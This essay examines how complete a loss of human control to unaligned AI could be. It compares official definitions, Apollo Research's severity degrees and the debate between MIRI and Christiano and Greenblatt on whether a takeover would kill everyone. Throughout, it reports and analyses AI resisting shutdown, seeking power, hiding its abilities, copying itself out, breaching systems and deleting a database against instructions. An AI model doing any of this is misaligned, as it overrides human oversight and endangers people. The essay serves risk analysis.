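# How complete the loss of human control to unaligned AI would be, and how to communicate it

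## What loss of control means and how its severity is measured

Loss of control means that artificial intelligence (AI) systems operate outside anyone's control and that people can regain control only at extreme cost or not at all. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, who helped to found modern computing, all raised this concern. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) traces it to Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*.

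People who study the risk disagree about how bad losing control of AI would be. Some expect everyone to die, others expect many people to live on under AI systems that no human can overrule, and others expect heavy damage that societies eventually contain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the evidence with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, describes experts who find extinction plausible and experts who do not. The doubters argue that AI will never gain the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Both arguments are about how likely loss of control is, not how much humanity would lose if it happened.

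### Transformative AI, alignment and power

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The term describes effects, so it could apply to one system far more intelligent than any person or to millions of less intelligent ones doing most of the world's paid work. Superintelligence is a more specific term for AI that is far better than the best humans at almost every intellectual task.

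Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to behave as people intend. A misaligned system has goals that conflict with what its developers, its users or society intend. A system's "goal" here means the outcome its choices tend to produce, and doesn't imply feelings or consciousness. Developers shape a modern AI model's behaviour by rewarding good outputs during training, rather than writing the behaviour line by line. Misaligned goals can arise because training reinforces whatever behaviour earned the reward, even if developers intended something else. Bengio and colleagues give two examples. In one experiment, human feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators but no better at answering correctly, because the feedback was a poor measure of what the researchers wanted. In another, an agent learned to collect a coin that was always in the same place, and kept going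 to that place after the researchers moved the coin.

Missing a coin hurts nobody, so a further argument is needed to show how people could lose power. That argument rests on what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called instrumental convergence, the idea that the same means are useful for very different goals. An AI system whose goal is to keep a shipping company's costs as low as possible could use more computing power to plan better routes and more money to buy better ships. If the staff switched it off, it could no longer cut costs. Computing power, money and uninterrupted running would be just as useful if the goal were to produce mathematical proofs or cure malaria. At present, people control all three. So if a system's goal differs from what people want, and it compares plans over a long enough horizon, the plans in which people keep the off switch can be worse for its goal than the plans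 in which they lose it.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) stresses that this argument is conditional. It doesn't assume that an AI hates people or is conscious, but it also doesn't show that every capable AI must seek power or resist shutdown. Whether an AI does so depends on its goal and the constraints around it. For a capable system with a narrow task and few permissions, seizing power may never be among the better options.

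The argument also includes almost nothing about what happens to people after they lose power. The House of Lords Library, the research service of the UK Parliament's upper house, says the impact depends on the system's powers and objectives. Bengio and colleagues add that it depends on whether the system works inside something critical, such as an energy grid or a financial system, what it can reach from there, and which actions it is authorised to take.

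### Power, recovery and people

The severity of a loss of control is better described by how much power humans lose, whether they can regain it, and what happens to them. A single scale from "mild" to "catastrophic" does not separate these.

An invented case shows that a loss of control can be severe by one measure and mild by another. Suppose AI systems run the world's electricity, freight and payments, and one spring they stop accepting human commands. They keep the electricity on and the shops stocked, and nobody dies, but no government, court or company can change anything they do. Humans have lost nearly all their power while living about as well as before. In the fourth year, engineers work out that they can stop the systems by cutting the electricity everywhere for a winter. They do it and humans regain control, but 40 million people die of cold, hunger and failed hospital equipment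 before human operators get the grid running again. The loss of power was almost total but temporary, and every death came from the recovery. If the engineers had found no way to stop the systems, nobody would have died and the loss would have been permanent.

The version with the recovery is far worse when ranked by deaths but far better when ranked by permanence. In the field's terms, both versions contain a takeover, in which misaligned AI systems seize effectively all power from humans. Only the version without a recovery ends in lasting disempowerment, the loss of humanity's meaningful influence over its own future, which can happen whether or not people survive. Neither version is extinction, a word that should refer only to the death of every human being.

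Gruetzemacher proposes a trade like the one in the example as part of a three-level emergency response to an AI system that works against human control. At the highest level, authorities shut down power and production and accept catastrophic collateral damage to prevent something worse. Gruetzemacher also notes that recovery could be impossible even if humanity survives. The outcomes could range from a dystopia to the complete marginalisation of humanity, and they would be locked in.

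### What the official definitions require

Official bodies have defined loss of control in at least four ways since 2025, and the definitions differ mainly on recovery. Under the Safety Report's definition, one of the narrower ones, AI systems must be operating outside anyone's control, and regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible". According to Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, the previous edition referred to "no clear path to regaining control", which left it uncertain whether cases where recovery was possible but very expensive counted. The new wording includes such cases.

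The Safety Report also distinguishes active from passive loss of control. In active loss, AI systems undermine human control, for instance by disabling oversight or hiding what they do. In passive loss, people rely on AI so heavily for decisions and other important social functions that they lose control without any system undermining it. The chapter on loss of control covers only the active kind, so its assessment leaves out gradual disempowerment, in which people could hand over their influence piece by piece.

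The *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of research priorities written after a meeting of scientists, companies and officials, includes both kinds. It keeps the older phrase about there being no clear path back. Read strictly, that phrase describes what people can see at the time, so a path might still exist and someone might find it later.

The European Union's definition does not require the loss of control to be irreversible. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) defines the risk as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI). The Code is a voluntary tool that 13 independent experts developed to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). It lists irreversibility only as one of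 six features that can contribute to a "systemic risk", which is roughly a risk from the most capable models with effects across the EU market. The broad definition makes sense for a document that companies use to decide what to test and guard against, because a rule that applied only after control was permanently lost would apply too late to prevent the loss.

The newest definition is close to the EU's. In September 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a United Nations panel of 40 experts, examined an incident from that summer in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The press release for the panel's brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), defines loss of control as people having no reliable way to steer an autonomous system, limit what it does or shut it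 down. People did stop the agents, but there is at least a case for calling the breach a brief loss of control under the panel's wording and the EU's. It is hard to see how it could count under the Singapore wording, because there was evidently a way to regain control.

So none of the four definitions strictly requires the loss of control to be permanent. The Singapore definition comes closest, the Safety Report's includes cases where regaining control would be extremely costly, and the EU and UN definitions have no recovery condition. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, chairs the Safety Report, sits on the steering committee of the Singapore Consensus and co-chairs the UN panel, so separate camps of experts can't explain the differences.

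The phrase therefore covers a wide range of events. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public sources, includes an interview with a policy practitioner who called the term "poorly defined to date". On the loosest reading, it includes a chatbot bypassing one of its own guardrails. All four definitions are about control and recovery, so a warning that "we could lose control of AI" could refer to anything from a week of disruption at a software company to human extinction.

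### Apollo Research's three degrees

Stix and colleagues tried to put some order into that range by searching 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies for detailed descriptions of loss of control. They found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official definitions, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for an estimate of the economic damage, either from existing studies of similar disasters or from a rough calculation of their own. Four of the 12 end in human extinction, two in engineered pandemics and two in the disruption of critical infrastructure. The remaining four are a war, a cybersecurity incident, an economic disruption and a case of mass manipulation.

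They placed the twelve on a chart with two axes. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which covers both stopping the AI system from doing more and stopping whatever it has already set off. (Their image is a row of falling dominoes: persistence measures how hard it is to halt the cascade, and standing the fallen ones up again is a separate job.) From the chart they derived three degrees:

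- **Deviation** is limited harm that people can easily contain. One of their examples is a coding system that wiped a company's database after instructions to change nothing. Another is a shopping agent that bought something when the user had only asked for the cheapest option.
- **Bounded loss of control** is great damage that people can contain, though with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. In one scenario an AI system locks human administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl until people pull the systems offline.
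- **Strict loss of control** is maximal and permanent harm, "such as" human extinction.

The threshold separating Deviation from the more severe categories comes from a 2011 US government risk assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion, or about $1.4 billion after inflation. None of the twelve scenarios falls below that threshold; eight are Bounded and four are Strict. Stix and colleagues conclude that Deviation should not count as loss of control, even though a literal reading of the EU definition would include it. That seems right if the term is to keep its force. They acknowledge, however, that a few small deviations may be early signs of something larger.

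The chart supports less than it appears to. Both axes use economic damage as a stand-in, on the reasoning that worse disasters and longer ones both cost more. Evidence from blackouts, pandemics, wars and recessions supports this well for ordinary disasters. But Stix and colleagues could not find separate figures for persistence, so they used the same dollar estimate for both axes. Every scenario therefore has the same score on both, and the twelve points lie along a diagonal. The chart cannot show a terrible event that people quickly stop or a mild one that nobody can stop, which are the cases that would make a second axis useful.

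The scale also compresses differences at the top. A score is 100 × log₁₀(damage in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴), so that $550 trillion, the figure for extinction, scores 100. The $1.4 billion threshold scores 62, and the least damaging of the twelve scenarios, at $30 billion, scores 71. A disaster that did a tenth as much damage as extinction would still score 93. Logarithms are a reasonable way to fit such different sums on one scale, but the gap between 93 and 100 does not measure the moral difference between a ruined world with survivors and extinction.

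The most serious gap is disempowerment. Stix and colleagues leave it out of scope because of its "uncertain nature", and they had little choice, because their method requires a calculable cost and economic damage is a poor measure of lost power. In the invented case above, economic damage might be close to zero during the years when the AI systems keep the shops full and obey nobody, so the whole episode would appear on the chart next to the deleted database. Extinction meets the requirement easily because, as they acknowledge, its cost is unusually simple to calculate. As a result, the top degree is illustrated only by four scenarios in which everyone dies, although its definition has room for other permanent catastrophes. The count of four against eight doesn't indicate how likely either degree is, and it provides no information about permanent loss of power with survivors.

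### Existential catastrophe without extinction

Philosophers had a category for that outcome well before the current definitions. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom defined an existential risk as one of premature extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of the potential for desirable future development. Extinction is one of his four classes. In the others, humanity survives but stagnates for ever short of the technology it could have had, reaches that technology in an irreparably flawed form, or reaches it well and ruins things afterwards. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), defined an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which could happen through extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, or a permanent dystopia.

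Stix and colleagues borrow this concept for the upper boundary of their chart, citing Ord. Read literally, that boundary would include a world where people are alive but have no say in their future. Sienicki and Sienicki explicitly treat extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment by AI as separate endpoints, and allow that people could survive the last and even prosper materially. They insist that each endpoint needs its own evidence, because an argument that AI could take power does not establish that it would kill everyone, and a disaster that wrecks most institutions may leave people able to rebuild.

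Permanence matters most under all these standards. A winter that kills 40 million people but ends with human control restored is not an existential catastrophe if civilisation recovers. A bloodless takeover that never ends may well be one, though the classifications disagree on the criterion. For Sienicki and Sienicki, the permanent loss of meaningful influence is enough. Bostrom's test depends on how desirable the remaining future is, so a world that AI systems governed superbly for ever might not count as an existential catastrophe, unless self-government is part of what makes a future desirable.

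## The view that everyone would die

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect that unaligned AI would kill everyone, leaving no humans for it to govern. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on aligning advanced AI, and Soares is its president. They set out their view in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and in online answers to readers' questions. In a podcast interview, Greenberg's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), Soares says that if companies build superhuman AI soon, with anything like modern methods, he expects it to rearrange the world for its own odd purposes, and "we die as a side effect".

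In *The Problem* (2025), a general introduction to the subject, MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments intervene aggressively and soon. If extinction could come only from a misaligned superintelligence, that figure is the chance that somebody builds one multiplied by the chance that it then kills everyone. Both chances have to exceed 90% for their product to do so, so MIRI's leaders must think that a misaligned superintelligence would very rarely leave survivors.

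The view that everyone would die rests on two claims. The first is that an unaligned AI would have no concern for people at all, and the second is that an AI with no such concern would kill everyone. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares (2023) argues only for the second claim. When readers objected that this didn't show that everyone would die, he agreed and added a note to the top of the essay to clarify its scope.

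### What an indifferent AI would do

An AI is indifferent in this sense if its goal gives no weight to whether people live or die. Soares repeats Yudkowsky's line that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else". MIRI compares this indifference to how builders treat crabgrass on a construction site. Soares adds the condition that more resources would help the AI achieve its goal. He also assumes that the AI is strong enough to do as it pleases, which is a separate dispute.

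The nearest resource is living matter. Animals eat plants and each other for energy, and an AI could burn living things for the same reason. Soares recalls that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area, though he says he hasn't checked the figure for years. This one-time gain is small in the long run, but he thinks an AI trying to expand into space would value the head start, because the universe is expanding and a delay puts some galaxies out of reach forever.

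A common reply is that the AI could leave Earth alone and mine asteroids. Soares answers that the sun holds far more energy than anything else nearby, so a very capable AI might enclose it in collectors (a Dyson sphere) or pull it apart, and Earth would freeze even if the AI never attacked anyone. An indifferent AI would harvest both the sun and the biosphere, as long as each gave more energy than it took to collect. The AI would lose less than a billionth of the sun's light by leaving a gap in the collectors for Earth, and much of what other researchers dispute is whether so small a sacrifice could save anyone.

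MIRI describes a cruder way for everyone to die, in which machinery builds more machinery and keeps doubling until its heat and waste make Earth uninhabitable, perhaps within a few months. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who disagrees with Soares on many points, wrote in a comment on Soares's essay that he found this kind of runaway industrial damage much more plausible than a Dyson sphere.

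None of this follows if the AI takes a few gigawatts and then stops, as many people stop working once they have enough money. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, answers that companies would not settle for such an AI, because they pay for systems that persist at hard problems. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, he argues, OpenAI would call it a failure and build another. His example of persistence is o1, an OpenAI model from 2024 that had to break into a computer as a security exercise. A bug had stopped the target computer from starting, so the model scanned the network, found an exposed control interface, started a fresh copy of the target and made it print the secret text it needed to win.

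This is good evidence of persistence, but weaker evidence that an AI would never stop seeking more, because the task ended once the model had the text. Yudkowsky has a more technical argument that it wouldn't stop. If training leaves an AI with a hundred tangled goals, only one needs to be a goal that a little more energy always serves slightly better. Even a lazy AI might find it easiest to build a successor that isn't lazy.

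Survivors would also threaten the AI's plans. Humanity would be no match for the AI, but people who have just built one superintelligence can build another with different goals, and that one might be a match for it. The AI could watch everyone forever and stop each attempt, but Soares thinks killing people sounds much easier than keeping up that surveillance against clever opponents trying to evade it. In this case the AI would kill people to remove a threat, whereas in the sunlight and waste-heat cases the deaths are by-products.

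### Why it would not trade with people

Soares argues that usefulness protects a species from a cleverer one only until the cleverer one can turn its parts into something more useful. In his view, cows have survived because people can't yet do that to them. Laboratories are working on cultured meat, and if they succeed, the number of cows may collapse, as the number of horses did after the car. He thinks a capable enough AI would likewise stop trading with people once it could rearrange their atoms into better trading partners.

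Economics appears to offer people more protection than that. Ricardo's law of comparative advantage shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, the invented country of Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania, also invented, needs 10 hours for either batch. If each country makes its own 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia instead makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs, and they swap 30 buns for 15 hot dogs, each has the same food as before, but Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45. By this reasoning, a superintelligence would gain from trading with people no matter how much less productive they were.

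The arithmetic assumes that Sylvania keeps its land and workers, but Freedonia could take the land. If Sylvania's fields are worth more to Freedonia than the trade is, and conquest is easy, Freedonia has more to gain from conquest. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues more generally that you don't have to pay people if you can force them to work or take what they have. Yudkowsky's historical example is the arrival of Europeans in America. After the car was introduced, horses' work no longer always covered the cost of their hay. People need food, sunlight and space, and a system far better than people at everything could presumably get more out of those resources.

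That seems right, and it means gains from trade can't guarantee anyone's survival. But there are still a lot of horses. Soares agrees, and says this is because some people like having them around. An AI that cared about humans, and enjoyed their company more than that of anything it could build from their atoms, wouldn't kill them either.

### Why they call the outcome overdetermined

Soares calls human extinction overdetermined, meaning that any one of several causes would be enough. An AI with no use for the biosphere might still darken the sun. If it left the sun alone, its factories might overheat the planet. Even if it needed nothing from Earth, it would still have a reason to get rid of the people who could build a rival. Someone who expects an indifferent AI to leave survivors has to explain why none of these causes would kill everyone.

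This makes the conditional claim that an indifferent AI would kill everyone fairly robust, but not the prediction that everyone will die, because all the causes depend on the AI having no concern for people. A modest preference for keeping humans alive would count against burning, freezing and overheating them alike. A fifth or sixth way for an indifferent AI to kill everyone wouldn't make an unaligned AI any more likely to be indifferent.

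### Why an unaligned AI would not care even slightly

In the 2023 essay, Soares wrote that making an AI care a tiny bit is "almost as hard as the entire alignment problem". He added that the AI must still care once it is extremely capable and has reflected on its own goals. He didn't argue the point there and only named two ideas for readers to look up. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any goal can go with any level of intelligence, so a more intelligent system isn't necessarily kinder. The second, the fragility of value, is that leaving out one part of what people care about can ruin everything else. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, one of the book's online answers, gives the example of a superintelligence that has every human value except a liking for novelty, and so might find the single best day and repeat it forever.

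Their account of how AI would come to lack concern for people starts from human evolution. Natural selection gave our ancestors a taste for sweet and fatty food, which led them to eat well in their environment. Once people had the technology to satisfy that taste directly, they made foods like Oreos. Soares told Greenberg that today's AI models are like those ancestors. A model that behaves helpfully in training may care about the right things, or about something strange that happens to overlap with them, and the helpfulness we see is consistent with both. He thinks the failures are more informative, and points to chatbots that have encouraged users' delusions even though they say, if asked, that doing so would be wrong. Those cases show that a model can end up with drives its developers didn't intend, but not that it has zero concern for people, as the argument for extinction assumes.

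Yudkowsky and Soares argue that alignment isn't a single scale, so an AI that behaves well 95% of the time isn't necessarily 95% good and may not leave people a decent share of the universe. They imagine an AI that picks up billions of preferences from its training data and spends a billionth of the universe on one of them, "free people getting what they want". They expect the other preferences to distort this one, much as people who love nature might still want to edit out the parasites that eat animals alive. The AI might also interpret the phrase in unpleasant ways, such as granting every wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity. It might hold everyone to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or decide that all animals count as people and build a paradise for nematode worms, the most numerous animals. It might scan everyone's brain into a simulation and leave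 the copies under the rule of whichever one first learned to control the simulation.

These examples do more to show that the future would be bad than that everyone would die. Humanity is extinct after the fatal wish, and presumably does poorly in the worms' paradise. Under the permanent values of the 2020s, people are alive but have no say, which is disempowerment. It is hard to say whether the scanned copies count as survivors. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that the examples aren't predictions and that they don't expect an AI to start down this path at all. Still, they mostly argue that an AI that cared slightly about people would rarely bring about a good outcome, and to show that everyone would die, they need to show that it would rarely keep anybody alive.

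Soares has conceded part of this. In his reply to Christiano under the 2023 essay, he called it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something rather like humans. But he expects such an AI to build an optimised imitation of humans, which he counts as killing us. He also wouldn't rule out a small future for humanity on a spare asteroid or in an alien zoo, and said he hadn't thought much about such cases because they matter little next to losing the rest of the universe. Christiano objected that minds form their preferences messily, which leaves many ways for an AI to care slightly about the civilisation that made it. Neither could test whether an AI would care in this way, and the claim that literally everyone would die depends more on that question than on facts about the sun or the biosphere.

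### How much certainty they claim

In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, another of the online answers, Yudkowsky and Soares write that they didn't mean the book's title to convey complete certainty. They compare it to shouting "Don't drink that! You'll die!" to a friend who is about to drink poison. The friend might reach a hospital, and a brilliant doctor might invent a cure that leaves them paralysed from the neck down. Nobody would want the shout to include that possibility, and even that outcome is terrible. They call it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI would kill everyone than that it would keep some people alive.

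The comparison explains what they mean by the title, but it can't justify their confidence. We know that poison kills because people have died from drinking it. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so confidence about what one would do has to come from the arguments about indifference and resources.

In October 2026, Soares gave a lower number, telling a podcast host that it looked more than 50% likely to him that "we don't have a decade" (Gioino, 2026, *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*). This is his estimate of the chance that the disaster will happen within ten years, which depends on when somebody builds a superintelligence and whether governments prevent it. It doesn't mean he now expects a less severe disaster. He said in the same interview that he doesn't think the disaster is inevitable.

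He also compared his confidence to playing chess against the grandmaster Magnus Carlsen: he would be sure of losing without knowing which piece would deliver checkmate. This is a fair reply to anyone who demands to know exactly how an AI would win. But unlike losing at chess, losing to an AI has no fixed meaning. An AI vastly more capable than people would presumably achieve its goals, but it takes a further argument to show that no one could survive.

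### An AI that still needs people

In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that losing a conflict with a powerful AI would look at least as deadly as if "everybody on the face of the Earth suddenly falls over dead". An essay from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, takes that picture literally and concludes that the AI would probably doom itself too. Power stations need staff and spare parts, and the chips the AI runs on last about five to seven years. Replacing the chips requires one of the most complicated supply chains in existence, and much of the skill is in the heads of engineers who learned it from other engineers. An AI that killed everyone before mastering all this would risk failing at its own goal. An AI with no long-term goal might not mind that risk, but it would also have less reason to seize the world's resources.

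Estimates of how long AI will need people differ widely. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a debate about when AI systems could keep themselves running and growing if every human died. Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation organisation METR, guesses that today's systems depend on tens of millions of people, but she thinks self-sufficiency is more likely than not within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, who writes about AI and robotics, puts the chance at less than 10% within 20 years, with a median of 50 years and a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens. He thinks robots are still too fragile and too clumsy with their hands. He also suspects that if everyone in the chip industry vanished, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with the machines and textbooks intact. Cotra expects companies to train AI on that industry's practical knowledge because it would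 be profitable, and she doesn't rule out a shortcut using tiny self-replicating machines.

Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that the AI could wait. MIRI expects a hostile superintelligence to make itself "indispensable or undetectable until it can strike decisively". Sable, the AI in their book's story, does this. According to the review on I'd Rather Be Writing, it hides its abilities, copies itself onto outside computers and releases a virus that causes cancer. People then need treatments that only AI can design, so they keep building computers for it. Sable later develops fusion reactors and molecular machines, and the heat from its spreading power plants finally kills people. Gioino reports that Soares has since said he would expect a real AI to be quicker.

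AI Impacts answers that people would notice an AI practising how to make chips or run a power grid much more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals. But companies are trying to automate those jobs, so the practice could look like ordinary business. The AI could also strike before it had a working chip factory, as long as it had enough power and working chips to last until it could build one. Chips that last five years would give it some time.

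The AI's dependence on human labour is a good objection to the claim that everyone would die suddenly, but not to the claim that humanity would eventually go extinct. Waiting does weaken the argument that the AI would kill everyone promptly, in part to prevent a rival superintelligence. While it waits, the AI needs millions of people alive, including those who know how to make advanced chips, who are best placed to help build such a rival. It would have to control what they built while they kept working, so humanity could lose control of its future years before anyone died as a result. If the wait began today, it would probably end within ten years on Cotra's forecast, but would last fifty years on Lee's median.

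## The view that humanity would lose all power but many people might live

Paul Christiano and Ryan Greenblatt accept that an AI with complete power and no reason to spare people could well kill everyone, but they doubt that a misaligned AI would lack such a reason. In his 2023 reply to Soares, Christiano put the chance that a takeover kills billions of people at about 50%. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published in September 2025 by Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, Greenblatt guessed that a takeover would on average kill about half of all people, with a 25% chance of extinction.

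Neither Greenblatt nor Christiano thinks a takeover would be acceptable because many people might live. Greenblatt's definition of a takeover excludes cases where AIs buy their power from people in deals they mostly honour. The survivors in his estimate have lost all control, and the dispute is about how many people would survive. He describes his notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative. Christiano asked readers of a similar list of guesses to treat each number as having half a significant figure.

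### What it would cost to spare people

An AI that had taken over and wanted to expand into space as fast as possible would have to slow down a little to keep its factories from killing everyone. Christiano guesses that the delay would be about a month, rather than a year. In the discussion under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt describes how the delay could be that short. The AI builds at full speed until it has enough industry to make shelters, pauses while it moves everyone into them, and then resumes building, even if that means boiling the oceans. Keeping Earth itself habitable would delay the AI longer, though probably still by less than a year.

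During the delay, some galaxies would move out of the AIs' reach. Greenblatt puts the loss at well under a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually use, and Christiano puts it between a billionth and a trillionth. Supporting people after that would also take few resources. In a comment on Hutchinson's *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill estimates that all of present civilisation needs about one part in ten trillion of the solar system's resources.

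If sparing people takes so few resources, even a very weak motive might be enough for an AI to do it. Christiano points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people spend far more than that on things they care about only slightly, such as honouring gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

Yudkowsky answers arguments of this kind in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. He compares the sliver of sunlight that Earth needs to $77.18 of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune, and notes that Arnault doesn't give $77.18 to just anyone who asks. This is a good reply to the claim that people would survive just because sparing them would take few resources. But Christiano and Greenblatt claim only that a weak motive to spare people would be enough, so the right comparison is paying $77 to avoid killing a stranger, which most billionaires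 would do, rather than giving a stranger $77.

A reader of Greenblatt's notes objected that a billionth of the reachable universe could still be a galaxy with a hundred billion stars, and that an AI might slightly prefer a living humanity to a dead one but prefer the galaxy much more. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents spends the whole fruit budget on peaches, rather than 1% of it on apples. Greenblatt replied that he means a different kind of caring, in which the AI would give up a billionth of its resources however many it had. He thinks few people would kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. His critics answered that this may be a quirk of human minds. They seem to be right that estimating the resources needed to spare humanity can't settle whether an AI would do it, because those resources are an enormous amount even though they are a tiny share of the total,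 and nobody knows whether an AI would respond to the amount or the share.

### Where a small motive could come from

The simplest possibility is that the AI cares a little about people for their own sake. Christiano argues that humans are the only example we have of highly intelligent minds, and they care slightly about what weaker creatures want. Humans kill cows when they benefit from it, but not for arbitrarily small gains. He thinks humanity would give more than a millionth of its resources to whatever weak creatures existed, so it would be odd to be confident that an AI would give less than a trillionth. Developers also train AI systems to imitate people, many of whom are kind, and to seem kind.

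Yudkowsky attributes human kindness to a list of evolutionary accidents, such as the need to trade favours in small groups and the use of empathy to predict other people. He argues that an AI with a different history would lack them. Christiano thinks the length of the list counts against this conclusion. If ten separate things each made humans a bit kinder, kindness looks less like a fluke, and other kinds of mind will have accidents of their own. He takes one version of the argument more seriously. Most human evolution happened before people were very clever, whereas developers keep training an AI as it becomes more capable, so training could remove kindness if it ever lowered the AI's scores. Christiano thinks such arguments could lower the chance that an AI would care slightly about humans to 50%, but not to 10%.

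An AI might also have practical reasons to keep some people alive. MacAskill suggests that it could have promised some people safety in return for help during the takeover, or could want living humans for experiments.

The remaining motives come from trade with other powerful beings. An AI spreading through space might one day meet aliens who want living humans, so it could keep some alive to trade. A stranger idea is acausal trade, in which two parties who can never communicate each do what the other wants because each can predict that the other will do the same. The partner might be a civilisation in some unreachable part of reality that aligned its own AI and feels sorry for those that didn't.

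Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, turns this into a concrete plan. If humanity succeeds at alignment and settles much of the universe, it runs many convincing simulations of societies that are about to build advanced AI. When an AI takes over in a simulation, the future humans watch what it does. If it leaves the simulated people in peace, and commits to doing so before it is clever enough to tell whether its world is real, the future humans give it ten real planets. If it harms the simulated people, they give it at most a server to run on.

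An AI that has just taken over our world might be unable to tell whether it is in one of these simulations. By sparing people, it would lose one planet if the world is real and gain ten if the world is simulated. If the AI wants as many planets as possible and puts the chance of a simulation at *p*, it should spare people when 10*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, that is, when *p* is above about 9%.

Soares doubts that the payment would ever arrive. Humanity might be so far from solving alignment that almost no version of it succeeds. If success needed 75 coin flips to come up heads, only about one version in 40 sextillion would succeed, and the successful versions couldn't buy the others a single star even with everything they owned. They also might not know what to offer, since one AI might want paperclips and another gold obelisks, and they might have better uses for their planets. Matolcsi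 answers that we should count the versions of humanity that branched off 200 years ago, which would vary much more in how well they did. He argues that nobody has to guess an AI's goal, because it can use a planet for whatever it wants. He also says that some people would certainly pay, because he intends to do so himself.

Another reader of Greenblatt's notes pointed out that some distant beings might bid instead for a frozen copy of humanity or a well-designed zoo, which are easier to store and sell than people living freely. Greenblatt would be surprised if the highest bidder wanted something that people regard as about as bad as death.

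He later put the chance that an AI would care enough for its own reasons at about 35%, although elsewhere in the same discussion he said roughly 50%. He gave trade about 75%, provided the AI takes acausal trade seriously and nobody offers more for something else. If the two were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.65 × 0.25, or 84%. But they aren't independent, as he acknowledges, because a world where kindness is common has both kinder AIs and more beings willing to make such trades.

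### When a small motive would not be enough

A patient AI would lose little by waiting a month, but one that valued the near future far more than the distant future could lose a large part of everything it wanted. Greenblatt thinks this is less of a danger than it sounds, because such an AI would gain less from a slow takeover and would be more willing to make a deal with people instead.

A race between several AIs would be worse. Going a few days faster hardly changes the total that the AIs get, but it could greatly increase the share of whichever one is ahead. Each AI might then lose too much by pausing, even if all of them would rather spare people. Christiano considers such conflict the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. AIs that could make binding agreements with each other would avoid it, so the danger depends on how well they could coordinate.

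The AI might also never get round to saving anyone. People and organisations are bad at acting on very small priorities that need few resources and are unrelated to their main work, and keeping humans alive might be such a priority for the AI. Greenblatt calls this plausible but unlikely.

These arguments concern AIs that have already taken control. A weak AI that is still fighting for control has much stronger reasons to kill, since people might shut it down or build a rival. It could release a virus to remove the opposition, or carry out threats to make governments give in, and a billionth's worth of goodwill wouldn't stop it. Failed takeover attempts could also kill many people. Greenblatt is somewhat reassured by human coups, which usually kill few people. His critics replied that coup leaders need a population to govern and foreigners to trade with, and an AI would need neither for long.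 That is a fair objection, although an AI that still depends on human workers would also have a reason to keep them alive.

One reader suggested that an AI could trigger a nuclear war and rebuild with whatever robots were left. Greenblatt guessed that a large nuclear exchange would kill under a quarter of humanity. He also noted that an AI gaining power gradually may do better by killing nobody, because mass deaths would provoke a response it could otherwise avoid.

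### How the estimate reaches one half

Greenblatt divides the deaths among three causes, the largest of which is industrial expansion after the takeover. He gives an 85% chance that the AI has at least a small motive to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that such a motive isn't enough, so a sufficient motive exists in about 70% of takeovers (0.85 × 0.80). He also gives perhaps a 30% chance that the AI has a much stronger motive and would devote over a thousandth of its resources to keeping people alive, which would overcome most of the obstacles. Some AIs also may not want to expand quickly. After these adjustments, industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity in about 25% of takeovers, and kills everyone in 15%.

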